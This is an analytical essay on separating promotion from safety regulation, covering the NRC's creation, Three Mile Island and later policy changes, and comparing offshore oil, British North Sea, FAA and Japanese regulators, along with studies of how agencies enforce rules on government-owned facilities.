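President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974, and the two new agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Energy Research and Development Administration received the national laboratories, the weapons programme, the breeder reactor, and energy research from the Interior Department and the National Science Foundation. It became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received licensing, inspection and enforcement, under five commissioners of its own. It also got an office for safety research, so that its evidence no longer depended on a reactor developer's budget. But the Energy Research and Development Administration had the laboratories and the unfinished test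 reactor in Idaho, so the regulator had to pay the agency that promoted nuclear power to run its experiments.

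## Did splitting the Commission fix the problem?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 with about 1,970 employees from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Another 6,320 went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which took over the AEC's role as promoter. The NRC began with the same regulators applying the same rules, so a utility building a reactor would have noticed little difference. The main change was that the regulatory staff no longer answered to commissioners who were also trying to develop a breeder reactor. Walker and Wellock describe the NRC as the "final arbiter of regulatory issues".

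Some of the research that the AEC had put off went ahead after the split. The LOFT reactor in Idaho ran its first nuclear-powered test in December 1978, and the emergency water cooled the core better than the calculations had predicted. The split probably helped because the NRC had no breeder reactor to spend the money on, although the scandal of 1971 had already made safety research harder to cut.

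By 1983, when Congress stopped funding the breeder reactor, the Department of Energy was responsible for promoting atomic energy. Wellock and Boyle write that both the Department and the NRC survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

The split left one combined mandate in place. The Department of Energy needs no NRC licence for most of the reactors it runs, so it both operates them and judges their safety. It had the same double role at the nuclear weapons plants, where contamination was so bad by 1988 that Congress created an outside safety board, which can make recommendations but not give orders. The weapons plants are a poor comparison with the NRC's record, because the work was secret and much of the pollution dated from before 1975. But the exemption from NRC licensing became important again in 2025.

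### The candle at Browns Ferry

The first serious accident came about two months after the NRC opened. In March 1975 a technician at Browns Ferry, an Alabama plant owned by the federal government's Tennessee Valley Authority, was using a lit candle to look for air leaks near trays of electrical cables when the flame set fire to the insulation. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment, including the backup systems engineers had relied on.

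Since the AEC had licensed the plant, the fire is weak evidence about the NRC's judgement. The NRC's response is a better test, and the results were mixed. It issued detailed fire-protection rules in 1980, and many plants complied by wrapping cables in a barrier called Thermo-Lag, which turned out to be flammable. According to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a report by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, eighty reactors still had not replaced it in the mid-1990s. They relied on patrols, which could spot a fire but not slow it.

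### What the inquiries found after Three Mile Island

Three Mile Island is a more direct test, because the NRC itself had granted the operating licence. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Pennsylvania plant's second reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control room instruments did not clearly show this, and the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted.

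The emergency cooling had started as designed, and the containment building held. Of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 escaped, and studies covering two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. The AEC and the NRC had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, but this accident began with a small leak that people misread.

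President Carter appointed the mathematician John Kemeny to lead the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission, as it is usually called, quoted a serving NRC commissioner who thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry." It concluded that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety.

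It criticised the NRC's use of the label "generic". If a safety problem affected several plants, the NRC could classify it as generic and license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had doubted the Fermi reactor, recommended further study of possible accidents, including unlikely ones, before the second reactor at Three Mile Island began commercial operation. The NRC staff called this a generic issue, and two years later the NRC licensed the reactor with the issue unresolved. POGO quotes an NRC spokesperson who in 1984 described the category of generic issues as "an accommodation to the nuclear power industry".

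The 1974 Act also left the AEC's two-stage licence in place, and with it the pressure that had made the Fermi permit so hard to revisit. The full safety review still came after a utility had spent or committed hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Kemeny Commission thought this could make the NRC reluctant to order major changes.

The NRC also had a warning before the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut off emergency water during an incident. The NRC's published account listed the incident as a valve malfunction and left out what the operators had done. The following year, an NRC inspector spent about five months trying to get his colleagues to take the matter up. He finally met with two of the commissioners a week before the accident, and they agreed that the matter deserved a closer look.

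Some of these failures look like continued promotion of nuclear power, and some look like industry influence. The NRC had considered requiring better instruments for diagnosing accidents as early as 1975, but the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, objected and the requirement stalled. Other failures came from muddled reasoning that could have happened without any bias towards nuclear power. The relief valve escaped the NRC's stricter design review because a second valve behind it could stop a leak, and the second valve escaped the review because the relief valve stood in front of it.

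The NRC commissioned a second inquiry from Mitchell Rogovin, a Washington lawyer. His report, published in January 1980, put more of the blame on a lack of management. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), in which Congress's auditors reviewed eight investigations, noted that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant. Even Devanney, who thinks the NRC is far too strict, accepts in *TMI Lessons* that the Kemeny and Rogovin reports are factual, though he considers neither fully independent.

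The theory of divided effort helps explain why separation achieved less than its supporters had hoped. Even an agency with no duty to promote has some tasks that are easier to count than others. Licences issued are as easy to count as reactors ordered, and a backlog of applications brings angry letters from Congress. Looking for patterns in old incident reports produces no visible result unless it prevents an accident, and even then the benefit may go unnoticed.

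Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. The Kemeny Commission proposed letting the president dismiss this administrator at will, which would have given up some of the NRC's independence to put somebody clearly in charge. Carter kept the five commissioners and gave the chairman more power.

After the accident, the NRC suspended new operating licences until February 1980, tightened operator training, stationed at least two inspectors at every plant site and opened an office to study operating data. The industry had learned that one company's accident could hurt all the others, so it set up its own inspection body. No American power reactor has melted down since, and both bodies can claim some credit.

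POGO thought the reforms had not gone nearly far enough. It reported that since 1984 the NRC had closed 33 of 62 high-priority generic issues without requiring any change. That doesn't prove leniency, because further study can show that a risk is small. More troubling, POGO counted at least 62 plants that had still not made safety improvements the NRC had already approved, some as far back as 1978. In 1993, inspectors told the NRC's inspector general that they had lost rewards or promotions for finding violations.

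### The charge that the NRC is too strict

Many supporters of nuclear power believe that the split made regulators too cautious. An official who approves a reactor that later melts down will face hearings and may lose their career. If the official instead delays a safe reactor by three years, the harm falls on the utility, its customers and the people who breathe smoke from the coal plant that runs in the meantime. Each new requirement may be sensible on its own, but nobody inside an agency with only a safety mission has much reason to add up the burden of all of them.

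Radiation rules make it harder to decide when doses are low enough. Regulators generally use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, starting from zero. They also ask plants to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. If the industry finds a cheaper way to build or run a reactor, it can more easily afford to reduce doses further, which arguably makes the reduction reasonable. It can then end up spending the saving on extra protection, however small the benefit.

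Devanney concludes that the AEC's combined mandate was right. The 1954 Act called for using atomic energy as widely as was consistent with health and safety, which in his view made one agency responsible for both. He says the plants of the late 1960s produced some of the cheapest electricity ever and harmed no member of the public. He would rather leave the tradeoff to a market with a well-defined scheme for compensating victims, but if a government agency must decide, he wants it to be responsible for the power supply as well as safety.

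Devanney's main foreign example is France. In the 1970s the French nuclear safety service was part of the Ministry of Industry, and the state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), effectively set its own standards. France built nearly all of its reactors under this arrangement and did not create a fully independent regulator until 2006. Devanney also recalls asking Indonesian officials to compare the dangers of coal and nuclear power. One replied that coal was not his concern, because his job as a nuclear regulator was to make nuclear power as safe as possible.

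The Indonesian official's answer is hard to defend as public policy. If a strict rule leads a utility to burn coal instead, the rule can cause more deaths than it prevents, and a regulator who never looks at coal will not find out. But Devanney's separate claim, that the 1974 split put the NRC in this position and so stopped reactor construction, doesn't fit the dates well.

### Costs and orders before and after 1974

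American utilities ordered about forty reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, the NRC's first year, when it had hardly had time to make any rules. After the oil shock, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had forecast and borrowing became expensive, so they cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. No utility applied for a construction permit between 1978 and the late 2000s, so applications had also stopped before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

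Costs were already rising before the split. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), the energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated that the real cost per kilowatt of newly finished reactors rose by 142% between 1971 and 1978. The AEC had granted these plants their construction permits, though the NRC oversaw the end of the work on some. Komanoff attributed much of the increase to safety requirements. His analysis supports the complaint that regulation made reactors expensive, but the increase began under an agency that also had a duty to promote them.

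Walker and Wellock compare two plants in New England. Yankee Rowe, licensed to operate in 1960, cost about $39 million for 175 megawatts, or roughly $220 per kilowatt. Seabrook, licensed in 1990, cost more than $6 billion for 1,150 megawatts, or over $5,200 per kilowatt. Consumer prices rose a little more than fourfold over those thirty years, so the real cost per kilowatt rose about fivefold.

Seabrook is an extreme case, and the NRC caused only part of its trouble. The plant is in New Hampshire, but its ten-mile emergency planning zone extended into Massachusetts, whose governor refused to help plan an evacuation. In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule that assumed state officials would do their best in a real emergency, whatever they had said beforehand. The rule allowed the NRC to review the utility's own plan and license the plant, which suggests that the agency gave at least some weight to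 the downsides of refusing a license.

The case against the NRC is stronger for the years after Three Mile Island, when utilities had to make expensive design changes to reactors already under construction. But regulation was one of several causes of rising costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase.

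French costs rose much less. The national auditors, the Cour des comptes, reported in 2012 that Fessenheim, which opened in the late 1970s, had cost €1.07 million per megawatt in 2010 prices. The last two plants in the series, Chooz and Civaux, cost €2.06 million and €1.37 million per megawatt. This is the best evidence for Devanney's view, but the countries differed in much more than their regulators. EDF was a single state-owned buyer that ordered long runs of nearly identical reactors, while dozens of American utilities ordered many designs from four manufacturers. French building also slowed well before 2006. EDF began the last reactor of the series in 1991, when it already had plenty of capacity.

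Japan is a riskier example for Devanney. He points out that Japanese companies built their reactors in less than four years on average while the regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan ended that arrangement because three reactors melted down at Fukushima in 2011.

The NRC has also tried to relax its rules. In 1990 it proposed to exempt materials that would expose nobody to more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, when its limit for public exposure was still 500 millirem. It said this would free staff for more important risks. Citizens at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC shelved the idea. Officials do learn to be cautious from episodes like this, as the over-caution argument predicts. But the anger came from outside the agency, and requiring the NRC to promote nuclear energy as well would probably have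 increased it.

The NRC does sometimes consider costs. Joseph Hendrie, its chairman at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, cited them when explaining to a congressional committee why the agency had not imposed stricter emergency plans on existing plants. According to the Kemeny Commission, the committee found that the plans would not have cost utilities much. Since the 1980s, the NRC's own rules have required it to show that most new demands on existing plants are worth their cost, unless a change is necessary for adequate protection.

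Companies with new designs have no such protection, and their complaint that the NRC is too cautious is more convincing. According to Walker and Wellock, by the late 1980s the complexity of licensing was a major deterrent to utilities that might otherwise have built reactors. The NRC simplified the process by combining the two stages into one. Only two reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, have since been licensed this way and begun operating. They were years late and cost more than $30 billion. Much of the overrun came from starting construction before the detailed design was ready. The NRC seems to have had too little reason to make licensing easier, but easier licensing might not have made the reactors cheap.

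### Congress and the president change the terms

By 2024 much of Congress had accepted a version of the over-caution argument. The ADVANCE Act, which passed the Senate 88 to 2 and became law that July, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include a commitment to regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The commissioners adopted the new statement in January 2025. The Act does not create a combined mandate, because the NRC still has no duty to make the industry grow. But it does make the benefits of nuclear power part of the agency's mission, which is close to what the more moderate critics had wanted.

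President Trump went further on 23 May 2025, when he signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One directed the NRC to decide on new reactors within eighteen months, reduce its staff and reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle. It also gave the NRC until November 2026 to completely revise its regulations. The order remains in force, but it cannot repeal a regulation by itself, so each existing rule applies until the NRC lawfully replaces it.

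*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that neither radiation standard has a well-tested replacement. It also argues that the government is using a supposed AI arms race to justify making nuclear regulators less independent.

The following month Trump dismissed one of the commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. The statute allows removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. However the courts rule on such dismissals, the remaining commissioners now know that a president may try to remove them. They were supposed to be able to refuse a licence without considering that risk.

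Another of the May orders used the Department of Energy's old exemption in a new way. Under a pilot programme, the Department authorises private companies to build and run test reactors outside its laboratories, with no NRC licence. In August 2025 it chose eleven projects. In January 2026 NPR reported that the Department had rewritten its safety orders for these reactors and shared them with the companies but not with the public. A company that wants to sell electricity commercially must still apply to the NRC. But the president has told the NRC to provide a faster route for designs that the Department has tested, so the regulator may rely on the promoter's safety findings. Walker's history of the AEC gives reason to worry, because the AEC's regulators also depended on evidence from the people developing the reactors. The case for the programme is that small test reactors produce operating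 data, which the AEC's regulators badly lacked.

The federal government is also acquiring a financial interest in reactors. In October 2025 it announced a plan with the owners of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse for at least $80 billion of new reactors. Under the announced terms, if the government commits to having them built, it will be entitled to 20% of whatever Westinghouse pays its owners beyond $17.5 billion. The government would then have a financial stake in a company whose designs the NRC reviews.

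The Department of Energy also lent $1 billion in November 2025 towards restarting the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019. Microsoft has agreed to buy the power for twenty years to match the electricity its data centres use.

Officials now cite AI's demand for electricity as one of their main reasons for hurrying. One of the May orders directs the Department of Energy to use advanced reactors to power AI data centres at its own sites. Guerra and Khlaaf doubt that faster approvals could meet this demand in time. AI companies have asked for between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies about one gigawatt and typically takes ten to twenty years to develop. Restarting a closed reactor is much quicker, but there are very few to restart. New plants would still take most of that time to develop even if licensing were a year or two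 faster.

The administration has also proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8% and removing nearly 200 posts. In a 2026 opinion piece for Fierce Network, Stephen Saunders reports that the administration justified the cut by calling the NRC's approach "outdated and overly risk-averse" and an obstacle to powering industries such as AI. Saunders notes that licence fees cover more than 80% of the budget, so taxpayers would save little, and infers that the real purpose is to weaken the regulator. That inference may be too strong, since the administration could sincerely believe the NRC is overstaffed.

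The proposal shows that fee funding gives a regulator only limited protection, because Congress still decides how much the NRC may spend. It also fits poorly with the wish for faster licensing. The NRC oversees 94 operating reactors, and the administration expects many applications for new designs. Licensing at the AEC was slow largely because it had too few people to review applications.

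## Did separating the roles work in other industries?

The Atomic Energy Commission was only one agency, and Congress split it just as reactor orders were collapsing for other reasons. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012), a Harvard dissertation that later became a book, makes a wider comparison. After the financial crisis, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima meltdowns, governments reorganised the regulators involved because they believed that a regulator with other duties regulates badly. Carrigan tested that belief across most of the US federal government.

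### Grading 144 agencies

Between 2002 and 2008 the White House budget office graded nearly every federal programme. Half of each grade depended on whether the programme had achieved its goals. Carrigan used only that half, because the rest covered matters such as planning. Carrigan matched 1,062 programmes to 144 agencies and averaged each agency's scores, giving better-funded programmes more weight. The budget office and the agencies had also sorted the programmes by type, such as research, grants or regulation. An agency counted as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type.

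| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 |
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulates and does something else | 38 | 47.9 |

The 38 mixed agencies averaged nine points lower than the other 106. If the two groups were alike, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 2% of the time. The gap is about 9.5 points, a fifth of the average mixed agency's score, when Carrigan adjusts for funding and political leaning or compares agencies within the same department. But the estimate is imprecise, and the comparison within departments is compatible with a true gap of anywhere from about 1 to 18 points.

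The mixed agencies did about equally badly at both jobs, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the others. This fits poorly with the usual account, in which agencies put promotion ahead of safety. It looks more like Tirole's "fuzzy" outcome, in which officials with several missions put less effort into all of them. But the averages would also be similar if half the agencies neglected regulation and the other half neglected their second job.

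Confusion about priorities seems to explain only a little of the gap. In government surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29% of staff at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% at other agencies. Adjusting for this difference reduces the gap from 9.5 points to 8.2. Having several jobs doesn't seem to be the problem in itself, since agencies that combined research, loans or grants with other work did not score significantly worse than the rest.

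Carrigan's later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that the harm comes largely from having to support and restrain the same target, and that agencies with more programmes are more likely to face this conflict. An agency that inspects factories and also funds bridges should therefore perform reasonably well, while one that leases the seabed to oil companies and then inspects their rigs should struggle.

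The scores are a weak measure of safety. They record success against goals that the agencies helped to set, and a programme could meet its goals for years before a disaster. A review published by the Cato Institute points out that a heavy-handed regulator that efficiently ruined an industry might also score well. The budget office, which worked for President George W. Bush, gave noticeably higher scores to agencies with a conservative reputation. Carrigan adjusts for that, but cannot adjust for every difference in how hard the agencies' work is, and Congress may give mixed mandates to agencies whose problems are already difficult. The data also do not follow any agency through a split, so they cannot show what happens when a government separates the roles.

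### America's offshore oil regulator

The United States has now switched three times between separating and combining these roles in offshore oil. Before 1982 the roles were separate, with the Bureau of Land Management leasing the seabed and the US Geological Survey supervising drilling and collecting royalties. According to Carrigan, the two agencies duplicated some work, overlooked other work and quarrelled over jurisdiction, while oil companies removed oil without reporting it. The Department of the Interior, which contained both agencies, responded by creating the Minerals Management Service, which sold leases, inspected rigs and collected the government's share of the money.

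On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, said the Minerals Management Service had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and would be broken up. The department's inspector general had found that staff in a Louisiana office took gifts from oil companies, which is a sign of regulatory capture. Some of the Service's scientists complained that managers gave too little weight to environmental risks when leasing the seabed, which fits the problem of a combined mandate better than it fits capture.

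Carrigan thinks the break-up was based on a poor diagnosis. Critics said that an agency collecting money from oil production would be reluctant to interrupt it. But the revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, used separate computer systems and had little to do with the inspectors on the Gulf coast. The two divisions competed for money, and until the late 1990s a budget increase for one usually meant a cut for the other. In 1997 Congress began letting the Service keep some of the rent from leases that were not yet producing oil, which critics saw as another conflict of interest. Carrigan replies that Congress fixed the amount in advance. The rent also ended once a lease produced oil, so an agency that wanted the rent had a reason to refuse permits.

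Leasing and safety were much closer together, since one division handled both. Here Carrigan puts more of the blame on politics. A 1995 law encouraged deep-water drilling by reducing royalties, and a 2006 law ordered the Service to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf for lease within a year. Between 1996 and 2009 the leasing budget grew by 3.7% a year and the regulatory budget by 2.3%. In a 1991 Gallup poll, Americans prioritized the environment over economic growth by almost four to one, but by early 2010 slightly more chose growth. Carrigan doubts that a regulator with no other duties would have behaved very differently, and suspects that if it had resisted, politicians would have accused it of going rogue.

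The argument about revenue is convincing, but the one about leasing is weaker. Carrigan notes that congressional hearings and audits repeatedly criticised the Service's royalty collection but hardly mentioned its safety work, and takes this as a sign that the Service was not sacrificing safety for revenue. But auditors can find a missing royalty payment in any year, while a weak inspection may go unnoticed until a well blows out. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts few complaints about safety even if the Service was neglecting it. And if political pressure was the main problem, that is a reason to make the regulator independent, which Salazar did not do.

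By October 2011 the department had replaced the Service with three bodies. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management leased the seabed, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement inspected the rigs, and a third office collected the money. All three still answered to the interior secretary. The presidential commission that investigated the spill recommended a stronger reform, a safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term, but Congress never created it.

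The new safety bureau was slow to improve. GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that it was still investigating accidents under policies written before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. In 2017 GAO put the restructuring on its list of high-risk government programmes. It also criticised the bureau's leaders for missing their own deadlines. Frank Rusco, the GAO official responsible, told Congress that headquarters had designed a new inspection system with outside consultants and made too little use of the bureau's experienced field staff. But Rusco also said the bureau had made much progress on safety and enforcement overall, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*.

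The split lasted less than fifteen years. On 10 July 2026 the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration and left revenue collection separate. The Interior Department's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, attributes the 2010 disaster mainly to operational failures by companies. It argues that two bureaus that shared offices and much of their mission had duplicated managers and computer systems. Carrigan had predicted coordination problems of this kind. But the order also presents the merger as advancing the administration's "energy dominance" agenda, so inspectors now work for an agency that the president expects to increase production.

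Senior Democrats in Congress have asked GAO to investigate because they fear that the department is "collapsing the firewall between resource development and independent safety oversight" (Northey and Stevenson, 2026, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*). People who investigated the system after the spill have given similar warnings (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The firewall was never very strong, because Salazar built it by departmental order and his successor needed only another order to remove it.

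It is too early to judge the merged agency. Burgum has told its director to expand the inspection programme and report back within a year. On its web page about the merger, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Department of the Interior promised no regulatory rollbacks. Within a month of the order, the department proposed to relax safety rules for Arctic drilling (Anchondo 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*). The merger probably didn't cause this, because the first Trump administration had tried to relax the same rules while the bureaus were separate. At the end of August, the agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was about to leave for Halliburton, the oilfield services company that cemented the Deepwater Horizon's well (Patteson 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Officials can move to industry just as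 easily from a separate regulator, however.

### Britain after Piper Alpha

Britain had faced the same choice in 1980, when an official committee considered who should inspect North Sea platforms. Most of its members chose the Department of Energy, which also licensed oil production and wanted more of it. Two trade unionists on the committee dissented, preferring the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator.

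On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform restarted a pump without knowing that its safety valve was missing, and gas leaked out. The explosion and fires killed 167 people. A Department of Energy inspector had visited the month before. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the department's inspections were too superficial to test how well the company managed safety. In 1991 the government followed his recommendation and moved responsibility for offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive.

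This separation was more thorough than the American one of 2011, because the inspectors left the energy department altogether and joined a body that already regulated chemical plants and other dangerous sites. The rules also changed. Inspectors had mostly checked equipment against detailed regulations, but now each operator had to submit a "safety case" showing that it had identified what could cause a major accident on its platform and had reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. The operator could not run the platform until the regulator had accepted the safety case.

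Britain has had no comparable platform disaster since Piper Alpha. Moving safety regulation out of the Department of Energy probably helped, since a safety case does little good unless the regulator has the expertise to challenge it and is willing to reject it. But oil companies had begun moving shutdown valves and improving escape routes before the Cullen inquiry reported, and a disaster on that scale would have frightened them into making some of these changes under any regulator.

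### The Federal Aviation Administration

Congress tried a much lighter reform in aviation. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had declined to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold, judging them not worth the cost. In February its staff had suggested that the airline might need to be recertified. Yet immediately after the crash the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, assured the public that ValuJet was safe. By June the FAA had grounded the airline and Peña was asking Congress to end the agency's duty to promote aviation.

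Congress agreed on paper that October. It removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's duties and made safety the highest priority. But it left the agency with a duty to encourage the development of civil aeronautics, which Biber could still quote in 2009. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they did not expect the FAA to change its organisation or functions. They mainly wanted to address the public's impression of a conflict.

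The Boeing 737 MAX tested the separation of roles. Boeing had fitted the aircraft with larger engines, which changed how it handled, and added software that could push the nose down automatically, relying on a single sensor at a time. When that sensor failed on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, the software pushed the nose down repeatedly and the pilots could not recover. The two crashes killed 346 people.

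The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees. A House committee reported in 2020 that important FAA officials did not know Boeing had made the software more powerful late in the design, and that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

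Changing the FAA's statute did little to address these problems. The agency depended on Boeing for engineering knowledge, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's regulators had depended on the reactor developers. Congress had also encouraged the FAA to delegate more work, including in a law passed weeks before the first MAX crash. And Boeing was still a national champion and one of the country's largest exporters. A law passed in December 2020 addressed the problem more directly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual Boeing employees who act for it and making it illegal for their managers to interfere with that work. When a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded similar aircraft within a day and then limited how many Boeing could build.

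The FAA's record looks better over a longer period. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American scheduled passenger airline killed more than one person. The agency had achieved much of the improvement in air safety before 1996, while it still had a duty to promote aviation, which supports the view that safety and growth reinforce each other in aviation over the long run. Separating crash investigation from regulation may have mattered more than removing that duty. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It cannot order the FAA to do anything, but it can publish the FAA's mistakes. In the ValuJet case, it listed the lack of smoke detectors and fire suppression among the causes of the accident.

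### Japan's regulator inside the industry ministry

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the two sides of the ministry, so a safety inspector might expect to work later for the people promoting the reactors. After Fukushima, it emerged that the agency had asked power companies to send supporters to public meetings about nuclear projects to ask favourable questions. This is some of the clearest evidence in these cases that a regulator was acting as a promoter.

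The effect on safety was serious. A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2012 that the agency had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima Daiichi plant could cut off all its electricity. It never ordered the owner, Tepco, to prepare for one. In March 2011 a tsunami did so, and three reactors melted down. The inquiry described regulators who had come to serve the power companies, so capture and the combined mandate both contributed and probably reinforced each other.

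But Japan had a second nuclear safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the industry ministry. In its 1990 guidelines, the commission told reactor designers they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, because repair crews would restore the supply. When it reviewed that advice in the early 1990s, it asked power companies to help write the justification for keeping it. So the separate body made the error that mattered most at Fukushima. It was small and mostly advisory, and it relied on the industry for much of its technical knowledge.

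Carrigan compares what followed to the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission. Within five months of the meltdowns, the government announced that it would take nuclear safety away from the industry ministry. The new regulator, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry, opened in September 2012 with the power to apply new safety rules to old reactors.

### Separating the reform from the disaster

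In each of these cases, a government changed its regulator soon after many people had died or a large area had become polluted. Companies were frightened, legislators were briefly willing to spend money, and engineers had just learned about a danger they had missed. Safety would probably have improved for a while even if the regulator had stayed the same. Interior officials now use this argument to defend their merger. They point out that the rules on well control and blowout preventers written after 2010 remain in force, and credit those rules, rather than the split, with making drilling safer.

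Because disasters are rare, it is even harder to judge the effect of the split. The Minerals Management Service lasted 28 years and had one catastrophic spill. If such spills happened at random about once every 28 years, and the 2011 reforms achieved nothing, there would still be about a 59% chance of going the next 15 years without one. The quiet period between the split and the merger is therefore very weak evidence that separation worked. Similarly, a few quiet years under the Marine Minerals Administration will not show that the merger is safe.

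Smaller events, such as gas leaks and injuries, happen often enough to measure, but a new regulator usually changes how companies report them. A fairer test would compare similar industries hit by the same accident, where only some governments separated the roles, but there are too few known cases for a convincing comparison.

The histories can show how a reform changed an official's position. Britain's offshore inspectors stopped working for the department that wanted more oil and joined colleagues who knew how to assess major hazards. They also gained the power to stop a platform from operating. Of these cases, Britain's is the strongest argument for separation. The FAA's engineers worked in the same offices after the 1996 reform and depended on Boeing as much as before. The American offshore inspectors fell somewhere in between, because they got their own bureau but remained under the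 same secretary.

These differences fit Carrigan's finding about agencies that must support and restrain the same target. Separation seems most likely to help when it frees the people making safety decisions from that conflict and gives them their own experts. But it causes problems when the two jobs need the same information. Before 1982, the offshore agencies lost track of oil partly because one managed the leases and the other managed the wells.

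## Do regulators go easier on companies the state owns or favours?

A government that owns a stake in a company still has a financial conflict of interest after it moves the regulator out of the ministry that promotes the industry. In a few industries, publicly and privately owned companies do the same work under the same law, so researchers can compare how regulators treat them.

### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

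Raw totals of violators are a poor guide to whether regulators go easier on public bodies. Davies and Probst reported in *Regulating Government* that public bodies accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the US Clean Water Act, but many of those facilities are town sewage works, which private companies seldom own.

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares government-owned facilities with others of the same type. Its air pollution data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. Its drinking water data cover 4,277 utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of these. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the standards in both fields, and the states do much of the enforcement. The comparison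 adjusts for differences between states and years, some features of each facility, and local poverty, income and unemployment.

They expected public facilities to break the rules more often. A private company can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but the manager of a city waterworks has to persuade politicians to raise charges. They also expected regulators to punish public facilities less, because a regulator cannot credibly threaten to close a town's only waterworks and the townspeople end up paying any fine. Public managers also have political allies who may get a penalty overturned.

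| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of air rules during the year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Listed as a high-priority air violator | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after breaching air rules | 1% less likely | No |
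| A fine after breaching air rules | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these gaps are small in absolute terms. Only about 5% of the power plants and hospitals were high-priority violators in a given year, so 20% more means roughly one extra violator per hundred facilities. The gap in monitoring violations is more substantial. The average water utility had 0.69 of them a year, and public ownership added about 0.18. These violations also reveal the most about management, because a utility may have a polluted river through no fault of its own, but it is responsible for testing the water.

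The evidence that public facilities break the rules more often is fairly good, although the gap for air pollution was no longer significant when Konisky and Teodoro included every large polluter. The evidence that regulators are lenient is weaker. Only one of the three enforcement results is significant, and it could reflect something other than leniency. Fining a city hospital moves money from one public budget to another, so a regulator might sensibly order repairs instead.

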